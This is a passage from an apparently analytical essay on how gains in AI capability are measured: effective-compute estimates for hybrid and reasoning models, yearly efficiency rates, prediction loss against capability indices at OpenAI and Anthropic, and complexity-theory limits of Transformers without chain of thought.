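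In hybrid models, the attention layers do most of the retrieving. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention in three hybrids, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. Keeping only 15% of the attention heads preserved nearly perfect retrieval. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid that keeps 20 attention heads from a small Llama model and converts the other 492 into recurrent ones. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers build the query the attention layers use to search the text.

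Hybrids show that efficient architectures can recall well, but their improvement still can't be expressed as a single gain in effective compute. Tripling the training data moved Mamba-2's phone-book limit from about 500 tokens to about 1,000. Adding a few attention layers, with the same amount of data, removed the limit over the whole length that the model had trained on. Mamba-2 needed those layers, and treating their absence as missing compute would have suggested the wrong remedy. Prediction loss still helped Waleffe and colleagues choose the share of attention layers, since about 8% gave the lowest loss in small models, but it didn't show how much recall would improve.

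The gains are also unequal when a Transformer is compared with a hybrid that has attention. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid to be closely comparable with an existing Transformer, Olmo 3 7B. The hybrid reached the Transformer's loss with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer, which are gains of about 1.5 and 2.0. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid scored 17.1 on a group of coding tests and the Transformer scored 19.6 with about the same compute, so the hybrid's gain on those tests was below 1. After a further stage of training, the hybrid was slightly ahead on code, 32.9 to 32.1.

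Merrill and colleagues also compared the models on RULER, which tests finding and combining information in long texts. With the same method of adapting the models to long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and the Transformer scored 70.9. At 4,000 tokens, the Transformer led 95.8 to 92.8. However, three quarters of the attention layers in the Transformer, Olmo 3, cover only the latest 4,096 tokens, so the hybrid's lead on long texts might be smaller against a Transformer with full attention in every layer.

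All these gains are much closer together than the Transformer's gains over Hyena, which ranged from 1.1 to at least several dozen. A single number is a reasonable rough summary when both designs have the components each skill needs. But researchers can only learn whether they do by testing the skills separately, and those tests may leave out the skill that matters.

The Chinese company MiniMax (2025) described such a case when it went back to full attention for its M2 model. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led the model's pretraining, wrote that an earlier hybrid attention design had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, including MMLU. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which combines several pieces of information to reach an answer. The team then built a proxy test for that weakness and improved the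 hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun did not know whether the test would still predict real performance at an even larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses.

Sun's account is a developer's description without published scores, so we can't tell from it how large the deficit was. It fits one of the few areas where the hybrid of Waleffe and colleagues did worse than the Transformer. On HotpotQA, which asks questions whose answers combine two documents, the hybrid scored 41.9 and the Transformer 48.2 with texts of up to 32,000 tokens. In another version of the test, where the researchers filled the rest of the text with distracting documents, the hybrid led by 38.5 to 35.0, so which model did better depended on the filler.

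Later training can also change the comparison. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that training hybrids on chains of thought can damage their long-range recall, and proposes a fix. A hybrid that matches a Transformer on recall after pretraining may therefore no longer do so by the time users receive it. MiniMax has since moved to another compromise, sparse attention, which looks back at only selected parts of the earlier text (*MiniMax Sparse Attention*, 2026). VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports an expected 15.6-fold speed-up in responses. A measure based on training compute does not count this saving, because it comes when the model answers.

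## How estimated gains differ from test to test

MiniMax could train a second model to find out what it had lost by using a new design. Outside analysts can rarely do this, so they estimate gains for commercial models from published scores and rough figures for training compute. The best-known estimates are for reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and the model did far better than the company's earlier ones on common mathematics and science tests.

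### From o1's scores to a multiple of compute

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which is probably GPT-4o plus reasoning training. For each test, the analysts fitted a sigmoid curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models as a function of their training compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's training compute.

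On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the estimated gain in effective compute was about 9x. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute already used for GPT-4o.

The analysts repeated the calculation for o1-preview and o3, and on two competition mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. They also applied it to Anthropic's models by assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 64,000 thinking tokens, its gain was four times larger on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond.

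Epoch AI describes parts of this method as "quite suspicious". One problem is that reasoning models also use more compute to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplies that by 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to reasoning training and longer thinking.

The baseline curve also makes extra compute look more effective than it was, because it attributes all of the improvement in newer GPT models to compute, despite their better pretraining methods. The estimated gain from reasoning may therefore be too low. The choice of model pairs is partly guesswork too, since o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

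Even the fourfold difference between the gains on Mock AIME and GPQA is only weak evidence that gains differ by skill. Among OpenAI's models, the gain was larger on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, but among the Claude models it was smaller. Both tests consist of competition mathematics, so the reversal probably comes from errors in the estimates or from differences in how the two companies trained their models. Either could also produce a gap of a few-fold between mathematics and science.

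### Tests where reasoning helps little

Some tests show almost no gain, which is harder to dismiss as error. Epoch AI compared the average scores of matched reasoning and non-reasoning models on the benchmarks in its database. Reasoning models did no better on about 10% of the benchmarks and scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others.

Reasoning models improved little on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's creative fiction test. OpenAI also reportedly found that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. The compute-equivalent gain on such tasks is about 1.

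Epoch AI attributes the differences mainly to how easily answers can be checked. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, which gives reinforcement learning a clear reward, but there is no such check for whether a short story is good. GeoBench scores may also depend on how well a model interprets images, which companies probably worked on less than mathematics.

Both explanations have exceptions. Reasoning models do better on VPCT, which also requires interpreting images. On AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, several of them beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute. Epoch AI thinks the explanations are roughly right but can't be used to predict the gain on a particular test.

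The 10% figure probably understates the share of work that reasoning training doesn't improve. Benchmark designers prefer questions with clear answers, and reasoning models are best at those. Tests drawn from everyday office work might include many more tasks like editing.

A later comparison, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found a similar split in the pace of progress across four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to the early data and checked which one best predicted the results of later models.

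For the first three measures, two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration.

WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Programs can also score WeirdML V2 automatically, so ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. What companies chose to train for probably mattered too. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysts could have missed a real acceleration.

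Gains already differed from test to test before reasoning models. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would match the gains from several earlier techniques on different tests.

| Technique | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: training on examples of followed instructions and on human preferences | Above 3,900 on following instructions | None on many language tests |
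| Extra training on cleaned scientific text | Above 67 on mathematics | About 5 on science and technology |
| The same, with a majority vote over many answers | Above 2,000 on mathematics | Above 6 on science and technology |
| Toolformer: training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Above 7 on question answering |

Most of these figures are lower bounds, so some of the differences between tests depend on which large models other researchers happened to evaluate. Toolformer's gains of 20 and 7, for example, come from comparisons with two different models, GPT-3 and OPT, so they may not show a real difference between skills. This can't explain InstructGPT's results, because the technique was equivalent to thousands of times more compute on one kind of task and gave no gain on many others.

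### Yearly rates and what they measure

Analysts often express gains as a yearly rate, the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed score falls in a year. Ho's 2026 Epoch AI newsletter surveys published estimates, whose error bars run from about 1.1 to 300. Ho's own estimate is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

A comparison of just two models gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on the MMLU exam. Converting that improvement into equivalent compute, based on the trend for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, gives a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

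Scher (2025), which gives one of the higher estimates in the survey, measured how quickly the training compute needed to reach a fixed score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, falls over time. For each of a series of scores, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. On the median line, compute falls 16-fold a year. The weighted average is nearly 60-fold a year, but it would be about 25-fold without the line for a score of 45, on which compute falls about 30,000-fold a year.

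Such extreme slopes can appear when the first model to reach a score used an unusually large amount of compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. Ho doubts that the comparison reflects genuine software progress.

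Catching up may also be quicker than advancing the frontier because followers can distil the leading models. Scher's rate is therefore a better guide to how soon a second company could afford to train a model with a given ability than to how fast the best models improve.

#### The same models on two tests

The clearest comparison between tests comes from one method applied twice to nearly the same models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 non-reasoning models released between late 2022 and early 2025. For their main test, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they fitted this equation:

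ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log10 C + d + v + e

The left side is the log-odds of the model's score, p. C is the model's training compute, d is an effect shared by all models released in the same period, v is an effect for the developer, and e is what remains for the individual model. Setting the period effect equal to the effect of extra compute gives a gain of 10^(d/b). The estimates were d = 0.692 and b = 0.789, so the shared gain between the first period and the last was 10^0.877, or about 7.5.

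On MATH Level 5, the shared gain was 11. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so the gains correspond to yearly rates of about 3.5 for MMLU-Pro and 4.4 for MATH. This difference is too small to be clear evidence of unequal progress, because changing b by one standard error in either direction, with d fixed, would move the MMLU-Pro gain alone to between about 5 and 14.

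The shared trend differed only modestly between tests, but individual models differed much more, especially in mathematics. After accounting for release date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as much on MATH Level 5. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers focused specifically on mathematics.

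The choice of models affects the result more than the choice of test. The paper also reports the equation fitted to 122 models from major developers, and separately to the half trained with less compute and the half trained with more. Applying the same formula to these results gives shared gains of about 2.2 for the whole group, 1.7 for the lower-compute half and 51 for the higher-compute half. Each half contains only 61 models, so its figure is very uncertain, but the two differ by a factor of 30 even though the test and equation are the same.

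#### Prices

Gains can also be measured by the price of using a model. Price reflects the compute used to answer questions, along with hardware costs and profit margins, so it can't be converted directly into training compute. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest non-reasoning model that reached a given score on each of six tests. The price per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

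The score level mattered as much as the test. On GPQA Diamond, the price of matching GPT-4 fell about 40-fold a year, while the fitted price of matching GPT-4o fell at close to the 900-fold maximum, a rate based on only four models released within seven months. Epoch AI also found that the median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it used only data from January 2024 onwards, so part of the variation between tests comes from the dates covered.

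In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole test instead of the price per token, because newer models, especially reasoning models, write more tokens. Among models with the best trade-off between price and score, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they used only open-weight models, which have smaller mark-ups because anyone can run them, and divided out the effect of cheaper hardware. That left a fall of about 3-fold a year.

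This study also found that costs on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A yearly rate for GPQA Diamond is therefore incomplete without the score that models had to reach.

### Better data and better model recipes

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better data and from better model recipes separately. They trained models with different combinations of public text collections and public recipes from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. A recipe includes the network design, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the training settings.

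The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. The 2025 text was far larger, and a trained classifier selected pages likely to improve a model.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute and better recipes a 3.7-fold increase. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, they total about 44-fold over six years, or roughly 1.9-fold a year. This annual rate is lower than the others, partly because the models were small and Patel and Han measured only pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so tests at 10^19 FLOP could miss much of the benefit of better designs.

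The choice of test could also favour improvements in data. Patel and Han couldn't compare prediction losses because the models had learned from different texts, so they used OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. A text filter that favours clear, informative pages could help more with such tests than with long programming tasks or unusual documents. The 12-fold gain was measured on this one group of tests and might be quite different on another.

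Patel and Han also doubt that the ratio would hold for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so careful selection of training text matters, but a large one can learn from more text of lower quality. They argue that much model research made larger training runs possible by preventing failures or reducing memory use. A comparison at a scale where the old recipe still works doesn't measure this benefit.

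### Noise, leaked questions and targeted training

Scores are noisy partly because tests contain few questions. Epoch AI's scores on GPQA Diamond generally have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. When it compared 33 of them with scores from another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, the two evaluators' scores differed by 2.9 points on average.

The equation fitted by Mertens and colleagues shows how such errors affect a gain. Suppose a new method raises a score from 50% to 68%. With b = 0.789, the gain is about ninefold, but it would be about sixfold if the true new score were 65% and about 14-fold if it were 71%. Errors matter more near the top of the scale, where moving from 90% to 93% counts as a threefold gain. GPQA Diamond may have a different b, but the calculation shows that small errors can produce two- or threefold gaps between tests. Small errors are much less likely to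 explain why reasoning models improve greatly on Mock AIME and hardly at all on GeoBench.

A second source of error is training text that contains test questions. The new model may have memorized the answers, which the analyst then counts as a gain in skill. Epoch AI warns that developers may also use their knowledge of a benchmark to guide training, and thinks this has become more common since 2024. Ho thinks test-focused training justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast yearly rates, because models do improve on tasks outside the benchmarks.

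Unlike leaked answers, targeted training data produces a real gain in skill. A model that practises on thousands of mathematics problems becomes better at mathematics, even if it doesn't become better at writing. Its gain should therefore shrink on other kinds of task but remain on new mathematics questions, where a gain due to leaked answers should disappear. Few published yearly rates come with a check on new questions.

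Which rate is right also matters for whether AI progress could speed itself up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this with fixed hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. One input is how fast AI systems become more efficient at research tasks they can already do. Tadepalli estimates this at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The estimate pools the fall in compute used to answer GPQA Diamond questions, about 3.2-fold a year, with three estimates based on training.

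Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens in the model, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. The acceleration happens in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Tadepalli needs the rate for AI research tasks, but the main estimate comes from multiple-choice science questions.

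## Prediction loss and tested ability in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

Epoch AI had to guess which model o1 was based on, and outsiders rarely know what a commercial model cost to train. In late 2026, two companies released some measurements of their own. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the prediction loss of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied with the losses of the Claude models. He also gave their scores on a capability index, so readers can rank the models both by how well they predict text and by how well they do on tests.

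OpenAI's figures are the losses of base models (models before reinforcement learning) on the company's own code. Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. GPT-3.5's perplexity on this code is therefore about 2.7, equivalent to guessing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newest model's is about 2.1.

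### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki argues that modern AI only looks like a collection of separate techniques. In his view, most of them harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the resulting claim that new and surprising abilities emerge mainly through progress on compression. Based on recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today.

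Code gives the clearest example of why prediction might require ability. Suppose a program works through a calculation and its comments give the result. A model that can follow the calculation gives the right number a high probability, while a model that has only learned what code looks like spreads its probability over many numbers. Any skill that helps to produce a text also helps to predict it, so a model that keeps getting better at prediction should pick up more of those skills. But a skill that matters for only a few tokens hardly changes the average loss, as the recall experiments showed, so the argument is weaker for such skills.

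Loss also has practical advantages, according to 机器之心's account of Pachocki's post: it sums up broad ability in one number, it does not saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the performance users perceive.

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties with limits based on loss, all of which Pachocki concedes. Companies' losses are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to any concrete test, it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

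Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a model's total loss on a word is 2 nats, its loss per token is 2 nats when the word is one token and 1 nat when it is two, though the prediction is equally good. Anthropic also uses different test text. Comparing a Claude model's loss of 0.237 with a GPT model's 0.761 therefore cannot establish which company is ahead, and Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two curves.

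### Equal loss, unequal scores

Most of Kaplan's reply is about advances that loss doesn't measure. He scored both companies' models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows some of his results, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Loss (company's own units) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
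| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less on the index. Any rule that turns lower loss into higher ability would rank GPT-4.5 above o3, so no such rule can reproduce the index. Stretching or squeezing the index scale does not change this, because the models stay in the same order. Ties in loss are weaker evidence. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss in the table, but their losses could differ in a decimal place that it does not show, and a steep enough curve could turn that tiny difference into 15 index points.

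Measurement error probably doesn't explain the reversal. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, both within two points of Anthropic's figures, with 90% intervals about three points wide. A second reversal, between the Claude models Opus 5.5 and the unreleased August model, is 1.6 points and could easily be noise.

The equal losses also support Epoch AI's guesses about which base models o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from. But o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o is 1 when measured by loss, while Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 9 from science questions.

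Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). GPT-4.5 illustrates the lower bound. It beat GPT-4o by ten points without reasoning training, so better pretraining helped by itself. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show why loss doesn't give an upper bound, since their scores span 22 points at practically the same loss.

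Pachocki could reply that the comparison is a little unfair, because the loss is measured on the base model and the score on the finished product, which has had reinforcement learning and may think for a long time before it answers. Loss measured before those later stages shouldn't be expected to rank the finished models perfectly. This is a good defence of loss as a measure of pretraining, but not as a measure of what a released model can do.

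### How much of the index follows loss

A rule based on loss alone fails, but loss might still account for much of the progress. Late in November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Anyone can download such models, so Ivanov could measure every base model's loss on the same text and correct for differences in how they split it into tokens. The analysis then fitted

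ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The estimate of c, the yearly rise in the index among models with equal loss, is 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so 52% of that pace (interval 35% to 75%) remained after holding loss fixed.

The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores with only two inputs. But the date stands in for everything apart from pretraining that improved over those 18 months, such as reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Later models also tend to have lower losses, so it is hard to separate the effects of loss and date with only 19 models.

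Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models. OpenAI's models suggest that the share can sometimes be much larger. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, AECI rose by 22 points, about three and a half times Ivanov's yearly rate, with almost no change in loss. That period included the switch to reasoning models, whereas every model in Ivanov's sample came after that switch.

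### Two accelerations at different times

The date when progress sped up also differs between loss and the index. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is between about 4 and 10, depending on how one fits the trend.

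METR checked the ECI and its own METR Capability Index (MCI) and found no break in either in early 2026. The ECI had sped up earlier. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist traces this speed-up to OpenAI in particular (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024). Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025.

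OpenAI's test scores thus began improving faster while its prediction loss was nearly flat, and they continued on their previous trend when the loss began improving faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. He attributes nearly all of the company's progress over that period to training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

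Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises an explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to work through a problem in steps. Progress on the second skill can raise test scores while loss barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores on them depend on both skills, and the balance between these skills has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

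As a hypothetical example, suppose better use of output tokens added 12 points to an index in 2025 and better prediction added 2. If the two contributions swapped in 2026, the index would rise by 14 points in both years and would not show the sharp downward turn in the loss curve.

The explanation requires that gains from using more tokens shrank at about the time pretraining gains sped up, or the index would have bent upward as well. That is a coincidence, but not a very unlikely one, since a company has to divide limited compute and staff between the two. One piece of evidence that fits is OpenAI's finding, which Kaplan acknowledges, that its models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and METR publishes notes of this kind as unfinished research that has had less review than its reports. A more direct check would be to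 give every model the same small allowance of output tokens and see whether those scores bend in early 2026.

### Objections to the 2026 break

The discrepancy would matter less if the break in the loss curve were an artefact, perhaps of a change in the tokenizer, the procedure that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many distinct tokens, so it can cover the same text with fewer of them, which raises the average loss per token. If it used 3% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.877 with the old tokenizer. That difference is larger than a year's progress at the earlier rate, so an uncorrected change could make progress from 2022 to 2025 look slower than it was. It would not explain a steep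 fall among models released after the change, unless OpenAI switched again.

The test text is another worry because it is a small sample, as OpenAI admits, and consists of the company's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, partly because recent models train on more code and so improve especially on code. Ivanov's results count against this explanation about code. Losses on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection were closely correlated across the 19 models, and the choice among them made little difference to the estimate. But those models came from other companies, and individual datasets agreed less well than mixtures did, so one small sample of private code could still mislead.

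Anthropic's loss curve is the nearest thing to an independent check, and it gives only mild support. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November the company's best unreleased model had reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April, twice the earlier rate. METR similarly reports that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

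Another objection accepts the numbers but disputes what the flat stretch means. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud, which would be enough time for another large training run, usually estimated by outsiders at three or four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated improvements, and then used computing power that had grown in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

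The backlog explanation fits the evidence fairly well. A company that kept improving its pretraining would have no backlog to release, which is consistent with Anthropic's smoother curve. A backlog also runs out, so the faster rate may not last. Pachocki's extrapolation depends heavily on whether it does. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the 2026 rate, but in about a year and a half at the earlier rate.

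### From loss back to compute

Researchers first worked out the scaling laws for loss, which makes published losses a natural basis for estimating effective compute, but two things are missing. The first is the training compute of each model. A baseline curve needs FLOP on the horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn that way. Kaplan gives only an upper limit, and only for his own company, Anthropic. He says most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

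The second is the floor, the loss E that no amount of training removes. Pachocki does not know its value for this code, and the conversion depends heavily on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the excess loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to 1 / C^0.2, so that ten times the compute removes 37% of it. GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. With a floor of 0.40, the excess falls from 0.504 to 0.361, a ratio of 1.40, and the fifth power of that ratio gives a gain in effective compute of about 5. With a floor of 0.65, the excess falls from 0.254 to 0.111, and the gain is about 63. Both floors are compatible with everything OpenAI has published, and with either, the formula gives GPT-4o and o1 the same effective compute.

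## Tasks a model cannot do without writing out steps

OpenAI's o1 has the same prediction loss as GPT-4o but scores far higher on tests, partly because it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs, gives one reason why this helps. A model that answers immediately can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations, and some problems need more of them as the question gets longer. For these problems, researchers can work out what written steps add and whether more training compute could replace them.

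### Why one pass is shallow

A Transformer produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer processes all tokens at the same time, using only the results of the layer below. If every operation in a sequence needs the previous result and takes one layer, Llama-3.1-8B can do at most 32 of them in one pass. A longer question gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

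Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates working on 0s and 1s. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length n and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with n, for example as n³ but not as 2^n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate can read any number of inputs.

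TC0 circuits have majority gates, which let them count, and they can multiply two long numbers or add up a long column of them. An attention layer mostly multiplies and adds, so a few layers of gates can reproduce it. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier result that a Transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that the model's numbers have about log n bits, just enough to state a position in a text of length n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, notes that essentially all known results on Transformers without a chain of thought put them inside TC0.

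A second class, NC1, allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, but each gate reads only two inputs. NC1 contains everything in TC0, and most researchers believe it also contains more, though nobody has proved it.

### Rearranging five cups

Suppose five cups hold balls A to E, and a list of instructions rearranges the balls. Each instruction has five numbers, one for each cup in order. Each number is the position of the cup that the new ball comes from. For example, 2 1 3 4 5 swaps the balls in the first two cups.

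| Step | Instruction | Balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A B C D E |
| 1 | 2 1 3 4 5 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 3 4 5 1 | A C D E B |
| 3 | 1 5 3 4 2 | A B D E C |
| 4 | 2 3 4 5 1 | B D E C A |

Counting how often each instruction occurs isn't enough, because their order changes the result. Carrying out instruction 2 before instruction 1 gives C B D E A instead of A C D E B.

A model with a chain of thought can write out the right-hand column, one line per instruction. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next instruction. Five balls have 120 possible arrangements, and there are 120 possible instructions, so the model needs to know 14,400 combinations no matter how long the list is.

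Without a chain of thought, the model can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs. Instructions 1 and 2 together have the same effect as the single instruction 1 3 4 5 2, and instructions 3 and 4 have the same effect as 5 3 4 2 1. Combining those two gives 2 4 5 3 1, which turns A B C D E into B D E C A. Each round halves the list, so d rounds handle 2^d instructions. If a round takes one layer, a model needs 10 layers for 1,024 instructions and 20 for about a million.

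The choice of five objects also matters. In 1986, the computer scientist David Barrington proved that a shallow circuit can rewrite any problem in NC1 as a list of rearrangements of five objects. If TC0 circuits, which have a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates, could find the combined result of such lists at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. With only four objects, a TC0 circuit can do this.

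### What written steps add

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Transformer of constant size can solve arithmetic problems and systems of linear equations by writing out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation. A model of fixed depth that answers directly would have to grow faster than any polynomial as the problems get longer, assuming that the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ.

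Merrill and Sabharwal made the result general by asking how a model's power depends on the number of steps it writes.

| Steps written for a question of length n | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which a computer can solve with very little working memory |
| About n | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the cups |
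| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows come from a construction in which a Transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The model writes one token for each step of the machine and looks back at its earlier tokens to work out what is on the tape. The construction needs slight changes to the standard Transformer design, but the limits in the first two rows hold with or without those changes.

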